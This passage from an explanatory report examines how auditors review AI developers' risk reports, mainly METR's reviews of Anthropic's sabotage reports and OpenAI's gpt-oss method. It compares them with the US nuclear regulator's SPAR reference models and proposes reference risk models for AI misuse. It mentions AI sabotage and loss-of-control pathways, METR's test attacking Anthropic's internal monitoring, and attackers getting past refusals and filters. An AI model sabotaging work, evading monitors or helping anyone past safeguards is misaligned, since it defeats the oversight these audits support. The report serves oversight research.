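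The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would choose the same option as sixteen who put it at 0.1%, but only 0.1% would support concluding that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also found several ways the survey might have produced overly reassuring answers. The survey's opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next threshold, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Such a follow-up can correct answers that overstate the risk, but it biases the results towards understating it, because nobody asks whether someone who answered "unlikely" misread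 the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the people it contacted, but METR had only summaries of the conversations. An auditor could ask the developer to follow up with all respondents or a random selection of them.

Even a well-designed survey might not have been enough. Based on its earlier trials of AI and programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. The survey also had only sixteen respondents.

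#### The missing answer

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but only 11 had chosen "unlikely" at first. Three thought the model could probably come to replace an entry-level researcher, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

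During the May review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" after follow-up and one missing answer. METR classified the miscount as a significant issue in how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

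The one missing answer out of 16 matters because Anthropic's case rested mainly on this survey and the answer came from someone whose first response had been worrying. The miscount was also hard to find. METR had criticised the same survey in March but still wrote that all five people changed their answers to negative ones. An auditor should therefore ask for each person's first answer and their answer after any follow-up.

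#### The missing path

Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that partial automation might be enough to cause harm. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously and lead to the dangers that worried Anthropic. In a fault tree, an OR gate would join full and partial automation, and Anthropic had argued against only full automation. An auditor can look for such gaps by asking whether the harm could happen before the system reaches the developer's threshold.

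Another gap in the argument was Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Anthropic assumed that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate research on, say, weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI systems with experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacked expertise in some of those fields. An auditor in that position should name the gap and bring in a specialist.

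#### The right conclusion with inadequate support

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because it had also run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

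An auditor should report both judgements, because they matter for different decisions. A reader who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous can rely on the conclusion, but one deciding whether to trust Anthropic's method for the next model should look at the support. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and said it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. The months of public use came after the model's release, so they could not have supported Anthropic's decision to release it. Waiting for that kind of evidence is unsafe if a model might cause a catastrophe.

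METR's grades can hide this problem. An issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion, so outside evidence for the conclusion can lower the grade of a serious flaw in the argument. METR said that without that evidence, it would probably have classed some of the issues as critical. A reader who saw only the grades might think Anthropic had made a better case than it did. An auditor who adopts the scale should first grade the support for the conclusion using only what the developer provided, then separately judge the conclusion and list the outside evidence behind that judgment.

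METR also published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey asked about. METR therefore withdrew one significant and one minor issue. Anthropic's changes made the description of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey stronger, and METR's verdict stayed the same. METR advised readers to use the original review.

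### Judging redactions

An outside reviewer who sees the full text can tell the public whether the developer had good reasons for removing parts of it. METR used four criteria in its sabotage reviews:

- **Scope:** what kind of information has the developer removed, and how much?
- **Justification:** do the stated reasons fit the removed text?
- **Balance:** does the developer's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
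- **Materiality:** does any of the removed text affect the reviewer's disagreements with the developer?

In the pilot, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much Anthropic's models differed from one another. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said more in the public version about what these passages contained.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR accepted all five, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

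The criteria apply only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. In May 2026, Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions, but its argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which readers could see only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. An auditor should ask about evidence that never appeared in the report as well as passages the developer redacted.

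### Anthropic's internal review

Anthropic has an internal review team, Alignment Stress-Testing. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader says the company's Responsible Scaling Policy mandates internal review. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of the pilot report. According to Bowman, the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and independently analysed many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion, as METR did. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern.

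Internal reviewers can see more and know whom to ask, which is a real advantage because Bowman says preparing the report required gathering information from hundreds of people. But they work for the company whose argument they are checking, so their agreement with it gives the public less assurance than an outsider's would. The agreement between the two reviews is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because METR received a draft of the internal review near the start of its work, which could have shaped what it looked for. An auditor who wants to give an independent second opinion should write down a first list of objections before reading anyone else's.

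### METR's review of OpenAI's method

METR did a narrower review for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risks or for cyber risks. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results of these experiments, but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on an older model, and also met the researchers.

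METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted, including five of the urgent ones. The review took place before release, so OpenAI could still run new experiments in response. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, the models were already in use.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for classing a model as High. It replied that it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain the reasons for them. METR could therefore check how well OpenAI had measured the model's capability, but not whether the result was low enough.

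OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. It asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, because it considered drafts confidential. With Anthropic, METR could publish reviews of two versions of the same report and list every issue it had withdrawn. An auditor should agree with the developer in advance on whether it can disclose changes between drafts, because readers need that information to tell what the review achieved.

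### The objection about good faith

In all these reviews, METR worked mainly from facts that the developer supplied. In the pilot, for instance, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models. A dishonest developer could give false answers or leave out damaging results, and a review of the argument might not reveal it. Buck, of the research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts about an AI system and analysing evidence that someone else has produced, and he counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysis.

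The reviewer may also have reasons not to offend the developer. A commenter on Buck's post compared AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because Enron was too valuable a client. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious version of this problem, but it depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March and May 2026 reviews. However, it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

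A reviewer can make it harder and riskier for a developer to lie. METR asked Anthropic to make its checklist answers available to employees, who might recognise a false one. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. A company that wanted to deceive METR would then have to rely on many people staying silent. In practice, the check was weak. Anthropic asked for volunteers, although METR could also approach other employees, and METR had interviewed only one person when it published the review. METR found no substantial inconsistencies.

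These reviews can also catch honest mistakes. The wrong answer about training pressure came from miscommunication inside Anthropic, which the company discovered because of METR's questions. But Anthropic itself disclosed the miscounted survey answer, and a developer that wanted to hide the miscount could have kept quiet. When METR published the pilot review, it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Such a review shows whether the conclusion follows, assuming the developer's facts are correct and complete. The auditor should list the facts it took on trust and say which would change the conclusion if false.

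A developer can also refuse to provide evidence. Buck points out that if the auditor then makes a best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by staying silent, but if the auditor assumes the worst, the rating may be wrong and lose credibility. His example is AI Lab Watch, which first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously. An auditor can largely avoid this problem by judging whether a claim is supported separately from whether it is true. The auditor can then report that the developer has not supported its claim without having to say that the risk is high.

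To rely less on the developer's word, an auditor has to establish some of the facts itself. METR has started to do this. In March 2026 it published the results of a test in which it attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

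## How the US nuclear regulator keeps its own models

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with Anthropic's own argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also reviews reactor operators' arguments, but it keeps its own reference models too, called the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models.

NRC analysts use the models mainly to judge how much a particular problem matters. When an inspector finds a fault or a reactor has an incident, the analyst calculates the risk twice, once for the plant in its normal state and once with the fault or incident included. The difference is the risk the problem added.

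The same calculation works for the cyberattack example, where 100 attempts a year lead to 0.2 successful attacks. If the filter stops working, all 20 attempts that defeat the refusals get through, along with the two from exempt accounts, and the frequency rises to 22 × 0.02 = 0.44 successful attacks a year. A month without the filter adds (0.44 − 0.2) ÷ 12 = 0.02 expected successful attacks. An auditor with a working model can calculate this without waiting for the developer.

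### From simplified event trees to every reactor

The SPAR models began as two sets of simplified event trees that NRC staff used in the early 1980s to study precursors, incidents that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC later developed them into full models with fault trees for each plant's systems, and improved how they treat power failures, pump seals and support systems such as cooling water. According to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, in 2015 the agency had 75 models covering all 99 operating reactors. By 2024 it had 67, which still covered every operating reactor.

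The range of hazards in the models grew more slowly. In 2015, every model covered failures inside the plant while the reactor was running at power, but only 22 of the 75 covered fires and external hazards such as earthquakes. By 2024, all of them covered earthquakes and high winds, but only 23 covered fires. NRC analysts cannot use a SPAR model to check the operator's estimate of a hazard that the model leaves out.

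Some of the fire models are also less independent than the rest. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, NRC staff took the fire scenarios from the operator's model. Such models contain thousands of sequences, so the staff merged similar ones. Reusing the operator's scenarios saves a great deal of work, but the SPAR model will repeat any mistake in them that the staff did not notice.

For more than 20 years, the NRC had no formal written process for making sure its models matched the plants. Its Inspector General recommended one in 2006, and the NRC issued its first quality assurance plan for the models that year. The revised version, *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), is the fullest public account of how the agency maintains its models.

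### Standard parts and plant-specific parts

Three things are the same in every SPAR model unless there is a reason to change them:

- **Structure:** developers build event trees in the same way and give equipment and failures standard names.
- **Failure data:** the frequencies of initiating events and the failure rates of equipment are averages for the whole industry.
- **Human error:** analysts estimate the chance that operators make a mistake with one method, called SPAR-H.

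Standard models let an analyst move from one reactor to another without relearning the conventions and basic assumptions. They also make it easier to study one problem across many plants.

Developers then fit the model to the plant by including its actual systems and the operating procedures that matter most to the risk. They also set the success criteria, which specify the equipment that has to work to prevent core damage, for example one pump out of two. If these differ significantly from the operator's criteria, the developers must record the difference, and the plan recommends testing how much it changes the result. The NRC also runs its own simulations of the physics of accidents to check some of the criteria. Some confirmed the existing criteria, and others led to more realistic ones.

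A model developer can replace the average failure data with the plant's own, but the NRC expects this to be rare. The plant's data must differ substantially from the average and be capable of significantly changing the estimated risk. The NRC's project manager or technical monitor has to approve the change, and the developer has to make it visible in the model. Without these requirements, a series of reasonable exceptions could turn the reference model into a copy of the operator's.

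SPAR models' fault trees for individual systems are generally less detailed than the operator's. But the models can be more sophisticated in areas where NRC analysts often need detail to analyse incidents, such as losses of outside power and common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several safeguards.

The quality plan generally sets Category I, the least demanding grade of the industry's PRA standard, as the target for SPAR models, with allowance for requirements that a standardised model cannot meet. Operators who want to use a PRA to change their licence terms must meet stricter requirements. In 2009, reviewers supported by industry groups examined one SPAR model for each of the two main types of American reactor. They concluded that, given the developers' limited access to data and resources, the models were suitable as "a check on the utility PRA" and as a source of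 questions about it.

### Upkeep

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the models under contract. Each plant has one model of record, the current version, which is the starting point for any analysis. The laboratory archives earlier versions and gives any variant its own label. Two analysts assessing the same fault should therefore start from the same model, and a later reviewer can find the version they used.

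Analysts who find a mistake enter it in a database. The laboratory logs the corrections and improvements that users suggest and notes whether it adopted each one. If an error could measurably change the results, it stays on the list until the developers correct it or decide it is insignificant. They must also tell users about significant errors.

The plan distinguishes updates from upgrades. An update adds new data or reflects a change at the plant, such as an extra generator. An upgrade introduces a new method, such as a different way of estimating common-cause failures. Upgrades need internal and external review in proportion to their effect on the estimated risk, and major ones need written approval from the NRC.

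Reviewers at the laboratory first check each part of a model, and the record must include their names, their comments and the developers' replies. The NRC's project manager then recalculates the core damage frequency. The manager's checklist also includes the option of comparing the 50 most important cut sets and the 50 highest Birnbaum measures before and after a change. The Birnbaum measure of a component's importance is the difference between the total risk when the component has certainly failed and the risk when it certainly works. If a change that was meant to affect only one pump reorders the whole list, it probably contains a mistake.

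The NRC can also hire another contractor to review a model. Under the plan, an experienced analyst who did not help build the model should be able to reconstruct its main results from the documentation with reasonable effort. This is a useful test of documentation for any auditor.

#### Temporary changes

Real incidents often involve details that a standard model leaves out. An analyst can add them to a working copy without changing the model of record. These changes have not gone through the usual model review, so the analyst is responsible for making sure they match the plant. A second qualified analyst reviews the finished assessment. If the work reveals an error in the model of record, the analyst reports it so the developers can correct it for everyone. The laboratory also makes special versions for particular cases, and other analysts are not supposed to use them.

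This arrangement lets the NRC respond to new facts without rebuilding its models each time. But it also lets an analyst adjust a model until it produces a convenient result, so a later reviewer needs the list of temporary changes as much as the result.

#### Falling behind the plants

Operators keep modifying their plants, and the NRC acknowledges that it cannot keep up with every change. In 2015 it aimed to significantly update 10 to 12 of its 75 models a year. At that rate, updating all of them would take six to eight years. It managed only six that year because of limited resources, and at that pace updating them all would take more than 12 years.

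To reduce the problem, NRC staff record changes that they know could affect the risk, even before the model includes them, and the documentation gives the approximate date of the plant design being modeled. In 2015 staff also made smaller updates to about 30 models for particular analyses and worked on refreshing the failure data in all of them. But they can only record changes they know about, and operators provide some of the information voluntarily.

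### The choice in 2016

In January 2016, NRC staff began to study whether the agency needed its own models at all. A committee of senior managers had asked for the study because of the annual cost. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) describes three options:

- Use the operators' models, and buy the software to run them.
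- Use the results that operators get from their models.
- Keep the SPAR models.

The industry preferred to supply results, according to NRC staff. The committee stopped work on that option because the NRC would have had to accept an operator's estimate without verifying it, which would have compromised its independence. An AI auditor who receives only a developer's final risk estimate cannot verify it either.

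Using the operators' models would have threatened independence less, because NRC analysts could have changed the assumptions and run the calculations themselves. They would also have gained more detailed models. But in 2007 the NRC had concluded that the operators' models were not ready for its use. They were not standardised, they did not support independent oversight, and maintaining more than 70 of them would have taken too many resources. Operators also used at least four different software packages. In 2016, NRC staff worried that they would lose the ability to study a component quickly or analyse a problem that affected many plants.

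Industry and NRC staff were also concerned about proprietary data. An operator's model can contain commercially valuable calculations, methods and algorithms, and a leak could harm the company's market position. NRC managers thought they could manage this risk because the agency regularly handles confidential information. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had not clearly set out and answered the industry's concerns.

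#### The cost estimates

The NRC's reactor regulation office estimated the annual cost of switching to operators' models and of keeping SPAR, with a discount rate of 3%.

| Fiscal year | Operators' models, low estimate | Operators' models, high estimate | SPAR models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.5 million | $16.9 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $4.9 million | $6.6 million | $4.5 million |

Switching would have cost more in the first year because the NRC would have had to integrate new software and hire and train staff. By 2025 the gap might have shrunk to $0.4 million, but even the low estimate for switching was above the cost of SPAR. Spread over about 75 models, $5.4 million a year is roughly $70,000 per model.

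In an earlier, less detailed estimate, the NRC's research office put the cost of SPAR at $3.0 million in 2017, and the cost of using operators' models at $3.2 million a year after a $7.9 million transition. The two offices' estimates of SPAR's cost differed considerably, but neither showed that switching would save money. The research office manages the SPAR contract, so it had an interest in the outcome.

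The reactor regulation office never finished its analysis. It did not discuss its method with the research office, and some of its staff did not know that the earlier estimate existed. Operators were reluctant to share detailed costs, so staff estimated labour costs from public data. When the staff briefed the committee, they used the research office's summary instead of their own more detailed figures. They also could not estimate the cost of a perceived loss of independence or of the effect on other federal agencies that use the NRC's modelling software.

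The committee ended the study of operators' models for existing reactors, citing the preliminary costs and the industry's lack of interest. The NRC Office of the Inspector General accepted that the obstacles were credible, but said the unfinished analysis could not support a formal policy. It recommended that the agency document its evaluation with reliable, verifiable cost data, so that staff would not have to repeat the work if the question came up again. NRC managers agreed, although some thought a 2007 letter to the industry already stated the agency's position well enough.

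The evidence for keeping SPAR is therefore stronger on independence and practicality than on cost. The estimates suggest that switching would not have saved the NRC money, but they are too incomplete to show how much its independence costs.

### Spain's standard model

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), decided to build its own models with the Technical University of Madrid. *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues, 2022) argues that a regulator finds it very difficult to keep track of all the assumptions in an operator's model, even after reviewing it. Staff who build a model have to choose the assumptions themselves and so learn which ones matter, which gives the regulator a reason to build one even if the operator is entirely honest.

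The team began with a generic model of a common design, the Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor with three cooling loops. They compared the event trees in Spanish operators' models with those in the NRC's SPAR models and others, then proposed a standard set. They did the same for fault trees, human actions and failure data. The regulator's experts examined each relevant difference and chose a common practice. The first version had 14 main event trees, 18 safety systems, 1,381 basic events (the individual failures at the bottom of the fault trees) and 38 human actions. It gave a core damage frequency of about 13 in a million per year.

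Starting from existing models made the work manageable and showed where the operators disagreed, but it also made the model less independent. If all the operators had left out the same failure, comparing their models would not have revealed it, and the team could have found it only from the foreign models or their own knowledge. The Spanish model also takes its equipment failure rates from American public databases, so it may share errors with the NRC's models.

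The team then adapted the generic model to one Spanish plant. Most of the changes were to the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. In the plant-specific model, pipes connect the system's three pumps, the valves are a different type, and there are extra operator actions. Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022), in *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, used both versions to analyse two real incidents. For each, they calculated the chance of core damage given that the incident had happened.

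| Incident | Generic model | Plant-specific model | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power after an earthquake | 166 in a million | 332 in a million | The generic model leaves out failures of room coolers |
| Automatic shutdown followed by failure of a feedwater pump | 12 in a million | 31 in a million | Linked operator errors are more likely in the plant-specific model |

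In the shutdown case, almost all of the difference comes from one combination of failures, or cut set, in which the operators fail to control the water level in the steam generators and then fail to start the backup method of cooling the core. The generic model puts the probability of this combination at about 7 in a million, and the plant-specific model puts it at about 25 in a million. The generic model identified the most important combination but underestimated its probability.

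### Are SPAR models conservative?

Some people in the American nuclear industry say that SPAR models overstate risk by giving an equipment failure a higher chance of leading to core damage than the operator's model of the same plant does. This could happen if the SPAR model leaves out a backup pump or a repair that the operator's model includes. An industry representative told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that risk models should be realistic and free of unnecessary conservatism.

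NRC staff replied that leaving out detail does not necessarily make a model conservative. They attributed most of the differences to boundary conditions and input assumptions, such as how long a piece of equipment was out of service, rather than to the models themselves. If they are right, adding more detail to the SPAR models would leave many of the disagreements unresolved.

The Spanish results support the staff's general point. The simpler model gave the lower risk in both incidents because it left out a way for equipment to fail and treated operators' errors as less closely linked. It also left out equipment that a human error had disabled before the accident began, which lowers its estimates further. However, Herrero-Otero and colleagues compared two versions of a regulator's model for only two incidents, so their results do not show whether American SPAR models give higher or lower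 risk estimates than operators' models on average.

Average failure data can also make a SPAR model's estimate too high or too low, because a plant with unusually reliable generators will look riskier than it is and one with unreliable generators will look safer. The NRC reported in 2013 that about 80% of its core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators', but this does not show which were higher. Even if the SPAR estimates were higher on average, the operators' estimates could be too low.

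The dispute is about which model the NRC should use for a decision. In January 2017, one operator asked the agency to use the operator's model when the two differed significantly and the operator's was more detailed and had passed peer review. The request is reasonable if the extra detail explains the difference. But as a general rule, it would stop the NRC from relying on its own model in the cases where that model gave reason to question the operator's. An auditor should ask which simplification caused the difference and whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

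### Policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the NRC was still presenting SPAR as part of its approach to risk, in a conference exhibit called *From Data to Decisions*. The same year, an executive order required the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens. *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (NRC, 2025) describes a broad review that the agency expected to save about 30% of resources. The NRC (2025) also announced a two-day autumn workshop on making PRA models more realistic, which was close to what the industry had asked for in 2017.

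None of the decisions known from this period replaces SPAR with operators' models. In its *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of January 26, the NRC approved changes to how it combines inspection findings, classifies their causes and prepares operators' licensing exams, but did not mention SPAR. In its *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of March 25, it approved a smaller programme of routine inspections and new criteria for deciding which findings are more than minor.

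These changes could still affect how the NRC uses its models. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the inspection plan, together with changes approved in 2025, would cut annual inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245. With fewer hours, inspectors may find fewer faults for analysts to assess and learn less about plant changes that the models should include.

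## Building a reference model for AI risks

AI has no established counterpart to the NRC's SPAR models, so an auditor who wants a reference model has to build one. The most detailed public starting point is a set of nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from a SaferAI-led project, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). Each model estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use the AI system's full capabilities, so the models contain no safeguards. An auditor could reuse much of this structure but would have to add the safeguards, which differ between developers.

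### The harm and its unit

The auditor first chooses a harm and a unit that can be used for every developer. Murray and colleagues measure all nine scenarios in US dollars of economic damage a year, which lets them compare an amateur's phishing with sabotage of critical infrastructure. But this measure excludes deaths and psychological harm. For biological weapons, an auditor would probably count deaths instead.

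Average damage can hide the events that matter most. An attack that does $5 million of damage once every five years and one that does $10 billion of damage once every 10,000 years both average $1 million a year. The SaferAI project did not model extreme losses separately, and its researchers suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss. A reference model for catastrophes should therefore count events above a fixed size. It could use the threshold in California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

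The auditor also has to avoid counting the same attack more than once. SaferAI's models estimate the worldwide damage from a scenario if every attacker uses AI. If an auditor applied that total to each of five developers, they would count every attack five times. A reference model used for several developers must therefore include the number of attempts made with each developer's system.

### Classes of attacker and failure

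For misuse, the auditor sorts attackers by skill. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. They combined these levels with types of target and attack, and kept nine scenarios. Two pairs of scenarios match the same attackers with a small and a large target, to test whether AI helps them reach better-defended victims. The modelling results showed no clear sign of this for ransomware and were mixed for infrastructure.

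Loss of control is harder to classify because the AI system itself does the damage. Modellers of cyberattacks can use a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An auditor could build a standard list by merging the pathways in published risk reports, such as the eight in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Like the standard model that Spain's nuclear regulator built from operators' models, this list could leave out a pathway that every developer had missed.

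The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues offers a partial remedy. The assessor goes through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can access or act on, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from known scenarios. For each, the assessor asks what harm could follow both if the system performed well and if it performed badly.

### The steps every path must pass

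Each scenario needs a short list of steps that an attacker cannot skip. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or gaining higher privileges. They include an aim only if failing at it would stop the attack. They decided against a detailed tree of attacks on one typical company network because no single network is representative and data on specific set-ups are scarce.

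The same reasoning applies to AI developers. "The attacker gets useful help from the AI system" fits all of them, but "the attacker defeats the output filter" fits only those that have a filter, so it belongs in the detailed analysis.

If an attacker can complete a step in several ways, the auditor has to choose how to combine their success rates. Suppose two methods of getting into a network work 30% and 20% of the time, independently. An attacker who needs both to work succeeds 6% of the time. One who can try both and needs only one to work succeeds 44% of the time, and one who has to pick a single method succeeds at most 30% of the time.

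A short list of parameters also leaves fewer correlations to overlook. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although a system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

The auditor must also define what counts as an attempt. A single phishing campaign can send thousands of emails, so if one developer counts campaigns and another counts emails, their attempt rates could differ a thousandfold for the same activity.

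### Generic and developer-specific numbers

A reference model is useful for comparing developers only if most of its numbers are the same for every developer. The auditor can set the numbers that describe the outside world and ask each developer for those that describe its own system.

| Number | Who supplies it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts a year | Auditor | Incident records and threat reports |
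| Chance of success without AI | Auditor | Past attacks and expert review |
| Damage per success | Auditor | Reported losses |
| Chance of success with AI of a given capability | Auditor | Expert estimates |
| The system's capability | Developer | Evaluation results |
| Share of attempts that use the system | Developer | Monitoring for misuse |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | Developer | Tests and monitoring for each deployment channel |

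The risk an AI system adds depends on how likely attackers are to succeed without it. In the cyberattack example, the 10 attempts a year that get past the safeguards lead to 0.2 successful attacks. Suppose the other 90 attackers carry on without AI and succeed 0.5% of the time, which adds 0.45 successful attacks, for a total of 0.65. Without the AI system, all 100 attempts would produce 0.5. The system therefore adds 0.15 successful attacks a year, fewer than the 0.2 in which it plays a part. This assumes that the system attracts no new attackers. If it does, the auditor needs separate attempt rates with and without it.

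To estimate risk without AI, Murray and colleagues used data from security companies, government agencies, police and the media, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. These data are skewed because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often conceal attacks. Jackson and colleagues also expect reliable data on attacks made without AI to become scarce as more attackers adopt it.

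The auditor can start by assuming that the safeguards stop no attempts, and credit them only when the developer provides evidence. The developer should state what share of attempts get past the safeguards in each channel, such as the public app, access for programmers, trusted customers and internal use. In the cyberattack example, a single figure of 0.1 would hide the fact that both attempts from exempt accounts get through, compared with 8 of the other 98. If anyone can download and modify the model, the auditor should assume that nearly every determined attacker can remove its refusals.

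### Carrying the uncertainty

The SaferAI researchers ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. They then fit a probability distribution to the answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a and b are the lower and upper limits and m is the most likely value. If the most likely number of attempts is 100 and the limits are 20 and 1,000, the mean is about 237, more than twice the figure an auditor would start with by entering only the best guess.

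A computer then draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the range of possible totals. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. This keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so the range shows how far the experts disagree about the total.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer order-of-magnitude bands, which widen quickly when multiplied. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. If each chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000.

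### Models available so far

An auditor has several approaches to draw on, though only SaferAI's provides worked numbers for a set of scenarios.

| Approach | Structure | Source of the numbers | Scope and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber models of Murray and colleagues | Four factors multiplied, with the attack divided into steps | Past attacks, nine human experts, simulated experts | Nine scenarios, with higher risk from AI in seven |
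| Framework of Wisakanto and colleagues | Paths from features of an AI system to harm | Assessors' judgement of the evidence, in bands | AI risks in general; a workbook that produces a report card |
| Network that Jackson and colleagues describe | Linked causes, including defences | Expert estimates, updated with new evidence | Cyber threats; a proposed way to set risk limits |

SaferAI's results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. The project approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

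In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was far higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably understate the risk. An auditor checking Anthropic would also rely on an Anthropic product to estimate the danger from the company's products.

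AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios, spying by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. They also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their results for the most capable AI also describe systems from October 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

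The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues covers far more kinds of harm, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An auditor could use it to search for missing paths, then build numerical chains only for the most important ones. The network proposal is better for showing how defences and attacks affect each other. Its probability tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex, so an auditor would have to keep the network small.

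Public bodies have begun to commission work of this kind. The EU AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for technical help with assessing general-purpose AI, including workshops on risk modelling, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the part on CBRN weapons for three years, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The group is to give the AI Office risk models, scenarios and thresholds, but FAR.AI did not say whether the public would see them. The British government's procurement site, Find a Tender, lists a contract of about £64,000 for a review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods.

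If the AI Office uses these models to check developers, it will have to watch for conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the three published approaches in September 2026 and reported no case of an auditor using one to check a developer. The argument for using them in audits therefore rests on their design and on experience in other industries.

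### From benchmark scores to probabilities

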